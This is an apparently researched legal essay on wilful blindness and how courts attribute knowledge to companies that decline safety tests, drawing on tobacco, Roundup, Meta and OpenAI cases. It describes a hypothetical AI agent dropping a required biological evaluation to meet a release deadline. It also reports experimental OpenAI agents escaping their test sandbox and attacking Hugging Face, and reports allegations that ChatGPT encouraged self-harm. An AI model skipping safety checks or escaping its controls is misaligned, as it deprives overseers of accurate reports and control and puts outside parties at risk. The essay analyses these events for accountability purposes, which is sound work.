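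The trial judge had told jurors to combine what SAIC's employees knew into "one collective pool of information". The D.C. Circuit set aside the False Claims Act judgment because this instruction let jurors find against SAIC even if no employee had known about both the government contract and the conflicting work, and even if the company had taken reasonable steps to find conflicts. The court quoted another appeals court's warning against assembling "scraps of 'innocent' knowledge" from officials who might never have spoken to each other. It also cited its own earlier ruling that several employees' careless acts do not add up to wrongful corporate intent.

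According to the D.C. Circuit, the government may be able to establish deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard by proving that a company's structure prevented it from learning that its claims were false. Congress wrote deliberate ignorance into the Act partly to catch executives who insulate themselves from what their subordinates know.

That could matter if Larkfield certified to a federal agency that its model was below the threshold. The lawyer's advice against written results is part of the company's structure, and it may have kept the engineer's concern from the person who signed. The government's case would be strong if Larkfield had adopted the advice after the previous model came close to the threshold, to stop bad news from reaching executives. It would be weak if the advice were an old rule covering every product and the engineer could easily have raised the concern by phone.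 Those facts look more like a communication failure, which the D.C. Circuit thought was not enough by itself.

Courts may also ask whether the employee who knew had anything to do with the wrongdoing. In *Jackson v. Abernathy* (2020, via FindLaw), investors claimed that companies had misled them about the quality of a surgical gown. A few employees had warned internally that the gown had failed several quality-control tests. The Second Circuit accepted that those employees knew this but would not attribute their knowledge to the companies. According to the law firm Simpson Thacher (2020), the complaint did not explain what part the employees had played in writing or reviewing the statements to investors.

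*Jackson* was a securities fraud case, in which claimants must meet an unusually strict standard before they can demand documents, so other courts may not follow it in other kinds of cases. Under *Jackson*, the suspicion of Larkfield's engineer would matter much more if she had drafted the biology section of the model's system card than if she had tried the virology problem out of curiosity.

On these facts, Larkfield is therefore probably not wilfully blind in the United States, but small changes could reverse that. The engineer might tell the lawyer what she saw, and the lawyer might then persuade the manager to cancel the evaluation without giving the real reason. In that case the lawyer, while working for Larkfield, would have suspected the problem and arranged to avoid confirming it. The manager's innocence would not protect the company, although privilege might make the conversations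 hard to prove.

### The English rule and the senior manager

English criminal law traditionally attributed to a company only the conduct and state of mind of the people at the top. In *Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass* (1971), a shop advertised washing powder at a reduced price but charged a customer the full price, because the shop's manager had not checked the shelves properly. The House of Lords held that his failure was not the company's, because he was too junior to count as its "directing mind and will". According to the law firm HSF Kramer, lawyers usually took this rule to mean that at least one board member must have had the guilty state of mind.

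The rule favoured large companies. *Crime and Policing Bill* (2025), a UK government factsheet, explains that prosecutors could easily identify the one or two directors who ran a small firm, but struggled to find anyone who met the test in a company that spread responsibility widely. Parliament relaxed the rule for economic crimes in 2023. Since 29 June 2026, section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has applied a similarly relaxed rule to all offences. If a senior manager commits an offence while acting within her actual or apparent authority, the company commits it too.

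A senior manager is anyone, whatever their job title, who plays a significant role in running, or making decisions about, the whole or a substantial part of the company's activities. Larkfield's head of safety probably qualifies, as does a product manager who controls the release of its main model, but the engineer probably doesn't. Hargreaves (2026), in *Section 250*, points out that a company can't defend itself by showing that it had reasonable procedures for preventing the offence.

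The change widens the group of people whose crimes count, but it does not let prosecutors combine several people's states of mind. One senior manager must commit the whole offence, including any mental element. If the product manager suspected nothing, prosecutors cannot use the engineer's suspicion instead. If the engineer had warned the head of safety, and she had cancelled the evaluation to avoid confirming the warning, prosecutors could rely on her alone.

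Outside this rule, courts sometimes decide whose knowledge counts as the company's by considering the purpose of the particular law. In *Meridian Global Funds* (1995), a New Zealand statute required investors to disclose large shareholdings as soon as they knew of them. Meridian's chief investment officer had bought such a holding without the board's knowledge. The Privy Council, a London court that then heard appeals from New Zealand, held that his knowledge counted as Meridian's. Otherwise, it reasoned, a board would benefit from paying as little attention as possible to its investment managers. A court could reason similarly about a statute requiring AI developers to report dangerous abilities, and treat the safety team's knowledge as the company's.

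### Measuring what a company could have known

Perrier suggests measuring a company's access to a fact instead of looking for an employee who knew it. The proposal draws on the philosophical theory of extended cognition, which holds that a notebook or phone can be part of a person's mind. By analogy, a company's databases and software are part of how it thinks, so what it knows depends partly on what it can quickly and reliably find out.

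Perrier scores a way of checking a fact higher if it is more reliable and lower if it is slower or more expensive. If a check has several stages, Perrier multiplies their success rates. Suppose the automated biology questions fail to draw out a model's ability 10% of the time, and the software that marks the answers is wrong 10% of the time. If these errors are independent, the whole check succeeds 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, so its error rate is about 19%.

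The company's overall score is that of its best available check. Perrier treats the company as able to know the fact if this score reaches a threshold that depends on the stakes. The company has actual knowledge only if it ran the check, and constructive knowledge if it could reasonably have run it. It is wilfully blind if it chose not to run a cheap or highly reliable check with a score approaching 1.

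The result for Larkfield depends heavily on the reference time, the period against which Perrier compares the length of a check. The table uses the earlier assumptions that the automated questions take one day and have a 20% error rate, while the uplift trial takes 60 days and has a 5% error rate.

| Reference time | Automated questions | Uplift trial |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| One week | 0.70 | 0.10 |
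| 30 days | 0.77 | 0.32 |

Perrier uses a threshold of 0.7 in a small simulation. By that threshold, Larkfield had the capacity to know what its model could do if the reference time is a week, but not if it is a day. No court has chosen a reference time, and each side's experts would presumably argue for the one that helped their client. The score for the automated questions also can't exceed 0.80, however fast they are, because they are wrong 20% of the time. It is unclear whether 0.80 is close enough to 1 for wilful blindness.

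A more basic problem is that the score leaves out suspicion. If Larkfield also made a small model that only plays chess, running the biology questions on it would take the same time. Assuming the questions were equally reliable, the score would also be 0.70. But nobody at Larkfield would have any reason to think the chess model could help someone make a pathogen, so skipping the questions would not be wilful blindness.

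In Perrier's own examples, someone already suspects a problem. In one, a data scientist working on a clinical trial notices signs of a serious side effect and suggests a simple statistical test. Her manager, afraid of losing regulatory approval, tells her not to chase "statistical ghosts". In another, a regulator warns a financial firm about suspicious payment patterns, and a senior manager postpones the search that would find them. Both would be good cases for a prosecutor, but mainly because a manager blocked or delayed a check after someone had raised the alarm. The score is more useful for proving the avoidance element than for proving suspicion, because a high score undermines the excuse that a test cost too much.

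The measure could also reward companies for having poor tools. Perrier's simulation compares two imaginary firms searching 62 documents, some of which use euphemisms such as "market harmony" for price fixing. One firm searches by keyword, and the other uses an AI system that searches by meaning. The firm with the AI system scores 0.83 on all four legal questions, while the keyword firm scores zero on two because its search misses relevant documents. A developer that never built biological tests might likewise get a low score and appear to know less.

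Perrier's partial answer is that a bank may still have constructive knowledge of fraud if it could build the fraud-detection system its rivals use but chooses not to in order to save money. But that is a judgement about what the bank should have built, which is much closer to negligence than to wilful blindness.

### When only a machine has raised the alarm

Now suppose no human at Larkfield suspects anything. An AI agent that helps with the company's research writes in its log that the new model corrected a mistake in a virology protocol and needs further testing. The log is thousands of pages long, and nobody reads that entry before the release.

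Under the traditional approach, Larkfield does not have the suspicion. Courts attribute the knowledge of employees and other legal agents to a company, and an AI agent is not a legal agent. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) explains that current law treats AI systems as property that can have neither rights nor duties.

Perrier goes further and would count the output of algorithms under a company's control as part of what the company knows. In one example, a medical-device maker's well-tested automated monitor reports a failure rate of 0.1%, twice the permitted level, and the company then has actual knowledge of a possible defect. Perrier does not say that anyone has to read the report first. On this view, Larkfield might know what was in the log, provided it had checked how reliable the agent's judgements were.

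Mukherjee and Chang propose using an AI system's behaviour as evidence about people. They treat the system's predictions as a stand-in for foresight, then trace its actions to the developers, businesses and users whose choices shaped them. For Larkfield, this would mean asking who set up the agent, who was supposed to read its warnings and whether anyone arranged for them to go unread. Mukherjee and Chang also cite Chopra and White on how hard it is to attribute an artificial agent's knowledge to its owner when the agent goes beyond its instructions.

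Their approach fits the suspicion element better, because it involves identifying the people behind an unread warning. If every warning in a log counted as the company's belief, a developer that monitored its models closely would face more legal risk than one that did not monitor them at all.

Automated warnings can still help prove that a person was wilfully blind. Suppose a monitor sends a Larkfield manager ten messages about the model's biological abilities. She reads three, becomes worried and sets her email to delete the rest. The three messages made her suspicious, and she deliberately avoided learning more by setting the filter. Perrier gives a similar example, in which a company filters out alerts from a reliable compliance system. If the manager had set the filter a year earlier because the monitor kept raising false alarms, it would prove much less.

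How much a warning should worry a manager depends on the monitor's record. When a well-calibrated monitor reports an 80% chance of danger, danger is present about 80% of the time. A manager who read such a warning would struggle to persuade jurors that she thought the chance was only 20%. Her doubts would be much easier to believe if nine out of ten similar warnings had been wrong.

An AI agent could also make the decision not to test. Suppose Larkfield tells an agent to prepare the model for release by Friday. The agent records that the model is probably over the threshold, then drops the biological evaluation to meet the deadline. The same system has produced something like a suspicion and something like avoidance, but no person has suspected or avoided anything. Mukherjee and Chang note a similar gap in copyright law, where a user's general instruction to an AI agent is not evidence that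 the user knew of, or was wilfully blind to, particular infringements. A claimant would have a better case if Larkfield's managers knew that the agent had dropped inconvenient tests before earlier releases and suspected that it would do so again. They would also need to have suspected that this model was dangerous, because a manager can know that an agent skips tests without believing that a particular test would have had a bad result.

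## Manufacturers and platforms that declined to study their own products

Several real companies, unlike the fictional Larkfield, have left records of deciding not to study the dangers of their products. Three of the fullest records concern cigarettes, the weedkiller Roundup, and Meta's social networks and virtual reality headsets. No court in these cases treated a company as knowing a fact because it had declined to do the study that would have revealed it, but the refusals still mattered. In the cigarette case, suppressing research was part of a fraud, and in the Roundup cases the missing tests helped justify punitive damages, which a jury adds to compensation to punish a defendant and deter others.

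### Cigarettes: keeping research out of American laboratories

In a 1968 memo, Helmut Wakeham, the research director of Philip Morris, urged the company to start biological research on its own cigarettes. He wrote that it had "a real need to obtain our own facts and data" so that it could answer public health studies. According to SourceWatch's *Need for Biological Research by Philip Morris Research and Development*, he also alluded to a rumoured "gentleman's agreement" that the big American tobacco companies would not do such research in-house. Wakeham suspected that some of the other companies were already breaking it.

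The US government sued the tobacco companies in 1999 under RICO, a racketeering statute. It alleged, among other things, that they had agreed not to compete on health claims or perform certain biological research, as the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Background and Frequently Asked Questions* explains. William Farone, a scientist who had spent 18 years at Philip Morris, testified that a gentleman's agreement had kept the companies from making cigarettes safer, according to California Healthline's *Former Philip Morris Employee Testifies in DOJ Case*.

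The companies' reasons are clearest for secondhand smoke. Internal documents discussed in *United States v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.* (D.C. Cir. 2009) show that the manufacturers considered research on it sensitive, partly because their own studies might produce unfavourable results. They set up a jointly funded research centre that would look independent, and used foreign organisations for the most sensitive work. Philip Morris also acquired a laboratory in Cologne. The company's president, Joseph Cullman, had written that in Europe it might do things "which we are reluctant to do in this country".

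The companies kept awkward experiments out of their American laboratories but still received many of the results, so they were not really ignorant. In 1982, researchers at a facility sponsored by Philip Morris concluded that the smoke from a cigarette's burning end, which makes up most secondhand smoke, was more irritating or toxic than the smoke a smoker inhales. The companies also followed outside research. Farone testified that he had never talked with a Philip Morris scientist who said smoking did not cause disease.

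After a nine-month trial without a jury, Judge Gladys Kessler found in 2006 that the tobacco companies had defrauded smokers. She found that they had suppressed research as part of the fraud, both to mislead the public and, in the D.C. Circuit's summary, "to avoid or limit liability in litigation". Courts that require a motive for wilful blindness look for much the same motive. Kessler did not need that doctrine, because she found that senior executives knew their public statements were false.

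The D.C. Circuit largely upheld her ruling. The government had to prove a specific intent to defraud. The court explained that a judge could infer this intent when a company's research showed that smoking was addictive, its internal memos accepted this, and a senior executive then publicly denied it, even if the memos may never have reached that executive. Sometimes there was direct evidence too. In 1971 Cullman denied on television that smoking endangered pregnant women or their babies, two years after Wakeham had given him information to the contrary. The court added that knowledge was so widespread inside the companies that the executives had at least shown reckless disregard for the truth, which was also enough.

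The agreement not to do research seems to have contributed much less to the outcome. Kessler considered Farone "impressive and credible" but concluded that the government had not proved that the companies deliberately chose not to use feasible designs for less hazardous cigarettes. The fraud lay in the difference between what executives knew and what they told the public. If the companies had done no research anywhere and ignored everyone else's, that difference would have been much harder to prove.

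### Roundup: the tests that Parry suggested

Roundup contains glyphosate, which kills weeds, and surfactants, which help it get into the plant. Regulators have mostly relied on long-term cancer studies of glyphosate alone. In 1999 Monsanto, which made Roundup, asked James Parry, a British expert on genetic damage, to review published studies suggesting that glyphosate products might damage DNA. Parry took some of the evidence seriously and recommended more tests, including tests of the finished product and its surfactants.

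William Heydens, a Monsanto toxicologist, was unhappy with Parry's advice. He told colleagues in an email that the company wanted an expert who was comfortable with glyphosate's genetic safety and could influence regulators. He said Parry was not currently that expert, and that making him one would take a lot of time, money and studies. "We simply aren't going to do the studies Parry suggests," Heydens wrote. In 2003 another company toxicologist, Donna Farmer, warned a colleague not to say that Roundup was not a carcinogen, because Monsanto had not done "the necessary testing on the formulation".

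Monsanto says that it later ran several of the tests and gave Parry more data, and that this answered his concerns. In the same email, Farmer wrote that the company could make the statement about glyphosate and had no reason to believe that Roundup would cause cancer. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and regulators in Canada, Australia, Japan and the European Union concluded that glyphosate is "not likely to cause cancer", according to the law firm Wiley's *Supreme Court Reinforces EPA's Primary Role in Pesticide Labeling*. But the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified it as probably carcinogenic in 2015, and thousands of people with cancer then sued.

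The emails are better evidence of avoidance than of suspicion. Heydens weighed a specific set of studies and rejected them, which could satisfy a court that, like the Ninth Circuit, treats a considered failure to investigate as deliberate. But neither email shows that its writer thought Roundup very probably caused cancer, so a prosecutor who had to meet the *Global-Tech* test would probably lose on that point.

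Edwin Hardeman, a Californian who had sprayed Roundup on his land for more than 25 years, developed non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system. On appeal, his lawyers' *Reply brief* (2020) argued that Monsanto had "willfully blinded itself", the public and regulators to Roundup's true risks. But he did not have to prove willful blindness to win punitive damages. California allows them on clear and convincing evidence of "oppression, fraud, or malice", and malice includes despicable conduct by someone who consciously disregards other people's safety. Conscious disregard is closer to recklessness than to knowledge, because a company can disregard a danger without having confirmed it.

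Judge Vince Chhabria split Hardeman's trial in two. Jurors first had to decide whether Roundup had caused his cancer, without hearing most of the evidence about Monsanto's behaviour. They found that it had, then awarded him about $5.3 million in compensation and $75 million in punitive damages. Chhabria thought the jurors could easily conclude that Monsanto cared more about "tamping down safety inquiries" and manipulating public opinion than about whether its product was safe. But he cut the punitive award to $20 million, noting that there was no evidence that Monsanto, unlike the tobacco companies, had known glyphosate caused cancer and hidden it. The Ninth Circuit upheld the lower figure in *Hardeman v. Monsanto Co.* (2021; summarised by Justia).

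Under Chhabria's reasoning, a refusal to test can justify punishment without counting as knowledge. He held that Monsanto deserved punishment for its attitude to safety questions, but he reduced the punishment because nobody had proved that it knew the answers.

Alva and Alberta Pilliod, a married couple, both developed non-Hodgkin lymphoma after using Roundup for decades. A jury awarded each of them $1 billion in punitive damages. The trial judge said she would order a new trial unless they accepted far less, and they did. According to the California Court of Appeal, Alberta's total award fell to about $56 million, including about $45 million in punitive damages, and Alva's fell to about $31 million, including about $25 million in punitive damages.

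That court upheld the reduced awards in 2021 and found that Monsanto had recklessly disregarded its customers' health and safety. The evidence included Monsanto's failure to study Roundup adequately and its attempts to influence the scientific literature. Juries do not itemise punitive damages, so nobody can say how much of the punitive award was for refusing to test.

### What *Durnell* changed

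A new claimant would now find it harder to reach punitive damages. In *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell*, a Missouri jury awarded a man more than $1 million because Roundup's label carried no cancer warning, but the US Supreme Court ruled against him 7–2 on 25 June 2026. The Court held that federal pesticide law blocks such a claim when the EPA has registered a product and approved its label without requiring that warning (Hjelmaas, *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*). Justice Jackson dissented, joined by Justice Gorsuch (Holland & Knight, 2026).

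The decision rejects the Ninth Circuit's conclusion in Hardeman's case that federal law did not block his warning claims. Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Holds FIFRA Preempts State Law Failure to Warn Claims* (2026) lists that circuit among the courts whose position the Supreme Court rejected. But the decision does not undo his judgment or the Pilliods', which had become final years earlier. It concerns the content of a pesticide label, not what refusing a test proves about a company's state of mind. People with claims that do not depend on the label, such as the Pilliods' claim that Roundup's design was defective, may still be able to seek punitive damages and use Heydens's email to support them.

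### Meta: lawyers and research on children

In September 2025, six current and former Meta employees alleged that the company had suppressed research on the dangers its virtual reality products posed to children. According to AFP's *Former Meta researchers testify company buried child safety studies* (2025), they said Meta had used lawyers to screen, edit and sometimes veto sensitive safety research after Congress began examining the company in 2021. They said the lawyers aimed to "establish plausible deniability" about harm to young users. A letter from Senator Blackburn's office summarises further claims that Meta blocked some studies and had researchers delete others.

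Two of the researchers testified to a Senate subcommittee. Sattizahn (2025), in *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn*, accused Meta of manipulating research to cover up dangers to its users. He had also described an interview in Germany in which a teenager said adults had sexually propositioned his younger brother in virtual reality. Sattizahn said his manager then ordered the recording deleted. Savage (2025), who had led research on young people's safety in virtual reality, wrote in *Statement of Cayce Savage* that Meta was not interested in listening to its users or putting their safety first.

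Meta denied all the allegations. A spokesperson said the employees had stitched together a few examples to fit a false narrative, and that the company had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including youth safety, in its virtual reality division since the start of 2022. Meta also said that privacy law required it to delete information collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent. If that is why the German recording was deleted, a court can infer little about motive from the deletion. But the privacy requirement does not explain why lawyers would veto a study before it began, if they did.

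In a 2020 Meta study called Project Mercury, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. American school districts suing Meta allege in a court filing that it responded by ending the research. Meta says it stopped because the method was flawed, since people who already believed Facebook was bad for them might have felt better because they expected to. This is a reasonable scientific objection, but a company that wanted the answer could have designed a better study. If the districts are right, Meta stopped because of a bad early result, which is among the riskiest ways of not testing.

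Juries in two states ruled against Meta in March 2026. In New Mexico, according to Newsday (2026), jurors decided that Meta knew it was damaging children's mental health and had hidden information about the sexual exploitation of children on its platforms. They ordered it to pay $375 million. The finding of knowledge concerned information Meta already had and did not depend on studies it had refused to do.

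The next day, jurors in Los Angeles found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent towards a young woman who said the platforms had addicted her. Applying the same Californian standard as in the Roundup cases, they also found "malice, oppression, or fraud", according to Fox Business' *Jury finds Meta, Google liable in landmark social media addiction trial*. Mealey's' *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026) puts the punitive damages at $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube. One juror said they had wanted the companies "to feel it", according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). Both companies said they would appeal, and Meta argued that nobody can link teenagers' mental health to a single app.

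Neither jury appears to have made a separate finding about the decision not to do research. A third trial, which might have examined the subject in more detail, ended in August when Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and strengthen its protections for children, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). The settlement, with 47 states, does not establish that the researchers' allegations are true.

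### How the courts used each refusal

| | Cigarette makers | Monsanto | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people inside believed | Smoking causes disease and addiction | Some studies raised questions about DNA damage, but staff defended the product | Children were at risk in virtual reality, according to the researchers |
| Research declined | Biological studies in their own American laboratories | Parry's tests, including tests of the finished product | Some research on children, and more work on Project Mercury (both alleged) |
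| Reason | Fear of unfavourable results and lawsuits | Time, money and Parry's lack of usefulness to the company | Deniability, according to the researchers; privacy law and poor methods, according to Meta |
| Use in court | Suppressing research was part of the fraud, but other evidence proved knowledge | Evidence of conscious disregard, which supported punitive damages | No separate finding |

The size of a punitive award depends partly on how badly the company behaved. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court told judges to consider, among other things, whether the harm was physical, whether the defendant showed reckless disregard for others' safety, and whether it acted repeatedly. It also said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. Hardeman's jury awarded punitive damages of about 14 times his compensation, which Chhabria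 reduced to just under four times. The Pilliods' final punitive damages were also about four times their compensation. In the Los Angeles case, the punitive damages equalled the compensation.

Suppose Larkfield's untested model contributes to an injury in California and the claimant wins $5 million in compensation. At the ratio the Roundup courts accepted, refusing a test could help add about $20 million in punitive damages, even if nobody proves that the managers believed the model was very probably over the threshold. But the claimant would have to win the underlying claim first. Hardeman had to persuade jurors that Roundup caused his cancer before they considered punishing Monsanto, and Larkfield's claimant would have to connect the model to the injury. That would be harder if a criminal had misused the model, whereas Hardeman had used Roundup as its makers intended.

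### What carries over to AI models

An email like Heydens's could be written at an AI company. After testing Larkfield's last model, one of Larkfield's virologists might send a list of four tests to run on the next, and a manager might reply that the company will not do them. That reply would help a claimant in the same way as a cancelled test booking. Staying ignorant to keep damaging documents out of the files can also backfire, because the refusal to test may itself be recorded. Heydens's email, which recorded Monsanto's refusal to do the studies, became one of the most damaging documents in the company's files.

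The distinction between glyphosate, the ingredient, and Roundup, the product, also applies to AI. A developer might test a bare model and then sell it with web search, laboratory software and other tools that make it more capable. A clean result would cover only the bare model, and a claimant would ask why nobody had tested the product.

The tobacco case is a warning mainly about what a company tells the public. The D.C. Circuit held that even a partly true statement can be fraud if the speaker intends it to mislead. If Larkfield's engineers acknowledge in internal messages that the model helps novices, and its chief executive tells customers there is "no evidence" of this, a court could infer fraud, as one did with Cullman's successors. Not having run an uplift trial would not help Larkfield much. Having a foreign contractor run the tests would not help either if Larkfield's decision-makers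 received the results.

AI models change much faster than these older products. A long-term cancer study in rodents takes about two years, but Roundup had been on sale for 25 years when Parry made his recommendations, so Monsanto had plenty of time. If Larkfield replaces its model every six months, a two-month uplift trial takes up a third of the model's commercial life. A court should therefore be slower to infer indifference from a declined uplift trial than from Monsanto's refusal. The short release cycle does not excuse skipping an afternoon of automated questions. Rapid releases also give a developer more chances to refuse, so one that turned down the same quick test on four models in two years would have a record of repeated conduct that took other companies much longer to build up.

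The number of possible tests is a bigger obstacle for claimants. Parry had recommended particular studies, so Hardeman's lawyers could say exactly what Monsanto had turned down. After an accident involving a general-purpose AI model, claimants can always name a test that might have predicted it, but the developer's not having run it proves little unless somebody had proposed it or earlier warnings pointed to it. VLSI had a similar difficulty with Intel's alleged ban on reading patents.

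Completing many tests does not fully answer a charge of deliberate ignorance, however. Meta's 180 approved studies do not show whether its lawyers blocked the ones most likely to find serious harm. An AI developer could likewise publish hundreds of results on coding, bias and mathematics but none on biology. Jurors would learn more by comparing the tests a developer approved with the ones it refused, and checking whether the refused tests were unusually expensive or just more likely to produce bad results.

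*Durnell* probably offers AI developers little protection. It depends on a pesticide statute that stops states from adding to federal labelling requirements and on an agency that approves each label. No federal agency currently approves warnings on AI models. If Congress created such an agency and gave its decisions the same effect, a developer could argue that federal approval blocked a state-law claim over a missing warning, even if the developer had declined to run further tests.

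The likely cost to a developer of refusing to test depends on how many people could sue. In one young woman's case in Los Angeles, the punitive damages against Meta were $2.1 million, only slightly more than the $1.9 million cost of the 2025 uplift trial in biology. A large company could treat either as a minor expense. The $17 billion settlement, however, is about 9,000 times the cost of the uplift trial.

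## What lawsuits and investigations say about AI developers' testing

The cigarette and Roundup cases went to trial, so judges and jurors weighed the evidence about what those companies did. The suits against AI developers are at a much earlier stage. Most of the public evidence about the developers' testing comes from complaints, which open a civil case and set out what the claimants hope to prove. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether a developer wrongly skipped or shortened its tests. Developers have admitted some of the facts, and those are more certain than the rest.

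### One week for GPT-4o

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after discussing suicide for months with ChatGPT, which then ran on the GPT-4o model. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. The *First Amended Complaint*, which their lawyers at Edelson PC drafted that autumn, contains the parents' account of OpenAI's testing.

According to the Raines, OpenAI planned to release GPT-4o later in 2024, but Altman moved the launch to 13 May after learning that Google would present a new model on 14 May. OpenAI then compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. They also say that Altman personally overruled safety staff who asked for more time for red-teaming. An employee said afterwards that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe.

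The Raines attribute the one-week figure to "reports". The Washington Post had published the story in July 2024 and included OpenAI's side. A member of the company's preparedness team, which tests for catastrophic risks, told the newspaper that a week had been enough to complete the tests, but admitted that the timing was "squeezed" and not the best way to do it. A spokesperson denied that OpenAI had cut corners. The team member therefore admitted that the testing was hurried, but the claims that the tests were inadequate and that Altman overruled his staff are still allegations.

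Other claimants have repeated these allegations. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) repeats the claim about the single week and quotes the same employee. Allan Brooks, who says ChatGPT drew him into a mental health crisis, alleges an "intentional decision to curtail safety testing" in Tech Justice Law's *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025). Repeating the allegations doesn't make them more reliable unless the new claimants have new evidence.

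If Altman did consider and refuse a request for more testing, that is better evidence that he avoided learning about risks than that he suspected them. The Ninth Circuit could treat the refusal as deliberate. The Raines say he wanted to launch before Google, which would excuse him only in a court that requires a motive to stay ignorant. In such a court, their explanation would count against them.

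Suspicion is harder to prove because the staff who objected wanted more time, which doesn't mean they believed GPT-4o was very probably dangerous. The preparedness team's tests also cover catastrophes such as biological weapons, so longer tests might have revealed nothing about how the model talks to a suicidal teenager. To prove wilful blindness, the Raines would need to show that someone at OpenAI already thought it highly probable that GPT-4o would encourage self-harm.

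### Testing one question at a time

The Raines also criticise the tests that OpenAI did run. When the company released GPT-5 in August 2025, it also published new scores for GPT-4o. The Raines infer from them that OpenAI had originally tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single prompts, where an evaluator asks one harmful question and records the answer without following up. GPT-4o had scored 100% on requests for self-harm instructions when tested this way, but it scored 73.5% in conversations with several turns.

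A few tests with longer conversations would probably have exposed the weakness. If a model fails 26.5% of such conversations, the chance of at least one failure in ten independent ones is about 95% (1 − 0.735^10). This assumes that OpenAI would have chosen conversations as difficult as the ones it used in 2025. Long conversations were also an obvious thing to test in a chatbot that people talk to for hours.

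That makes the omission of longer tests look careless, but not necessarily deliberate. A single-prompt test does show how a model behaves in short exchanges, whereas the inquiries in *Musselman* were never going to produce a real answer. The Raines call the deficiencies "willful", but they infer this from the scores. Their claim that the developer deliberately avoided testing would be much stronger if an engineer had proposed longer tests and a manager had refused because they expected the model to do badly.

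On 26 August 2025, the day the Raines first sued, OpenAI wrote in a blog post that it had "learned over time" that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. The Raines argue that OpenAI either discovered this in the shortened tests and released GPT-4o anyway, or learned it in the following months and kept the model on sale. Either way, they are alleging actual knowledge. OpenAI has admitted that the weakness exists and that it knew about it by August 2025, but it has not admitted knowing before Adam Raine died.

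The case has since moved further from wilful blindness. The amended complaint adds a claim that OpenAI twice loosened ChatGPT's rules on discussing suicide, in May 2024 and February 2025. *News Alert* (2025), a notice publicising the amendment, says it changes the legal theory from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct. Harrison Dupré's *OpenAI Faces New Allegations in Teen's Death* quotes a promise to prove that OpenAI made its product less safe "with full knowledge" that people would die.

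According to eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen's Death*, OpenAI declined to discuss the specifics but said that it continuously refines its systems to improve safety. In its November 2025 court answer, OpenAI denied causing Raine's death and blamed his misuse of ChatGPT.

A jury could decide most of the Raines' case against OpenAI without asking what the company knew, because their main claims, product liability and negligence, don't require actual knowledge. The company's state of mind would matter mostly for punitive damages, under the same California standard as in the Roundup cases.

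### Nine states and the risks OpenAI allegedly knew about

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. In the *Complaint* (2026), Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier alleges that the company pursued market share "despite knowing the danger of ChatGPT" while advertising it as safe. He wants to hold OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, personally liable for what Uthmeier calls "reckless and willful" conduct. The attorney general's office also alleges in a press release that OpenAI disregarded repeated warnings from experts inside and outside the company. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

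On 14 October, eight more states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. They allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT too agreeable, misled consumers about its safety and did not adequately disclose known risks, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). OpenAI replied that its protections for young users are better than those of many competitors and that no system can be perfect, as Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports.

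A charge of concealing known risks is closer to the tobacco case than to *Global-Tech*, because a company cannot conceal a risk it has not discovered. But the states may not need to prove knowledge. Florida can collect civil penalties for a wilful violation of its consumer law if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive, and "should have known" covers a developer that carelessly failed to test.

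Some of the states also want courts to restrict work on self-improving AI models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values. If a court agreed, OpenAI would gain nothing by staying ignorant, because it could not proceed with a model it had not examined.

A woman in California has sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT fed her stalker's delusions and that the company knew he was dangerous, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*. She alleges the kind of specific knowledge that the claimants against YouTube and Cox could not show. Wilful blindness could matter a great deal if OpenAI staff had received a warning about him and chosen not to read it.

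Uthmeier also announced in April 2026 that he would subpoena OpenAI over a mass shooting at Florida State University in which the gunman had allegedly used ChatGPT. All the suits described here are civil. The federal rule on aiding a crime requires intent to help, and evidence of poor testing would do little to show that OpenAI intended to help the gunman.

### When the test itself did the damage

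In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models when agents running on them escaped their isolated environment. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over roughly two and a half days. OpenAI admitted in an August report that its models had bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI did not notice the attack until well after Hugging Face had contained it and someone had alerted the FBI, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

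State officials reacted quickly. Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird's office sent OpenAI a letter on behalf of several states on 4 August (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). Alabama issued a subpoena later that month over what its attorney general's office called a "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards" (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). California Attorney General Rob Bonta served a subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November.

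In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it "knew to be dangerous" in an environment they could escape from, without proper oversight and against its own internal policies. He does not accuse OpenAI of refusing to test. He blames a culture that puts growth and speed before safety. He also objects that OpenAI removes safeguards from its models during experiments. That is normal in capability evaluations, so the better criticism is that a model without safeguards needs a more secure test environment.

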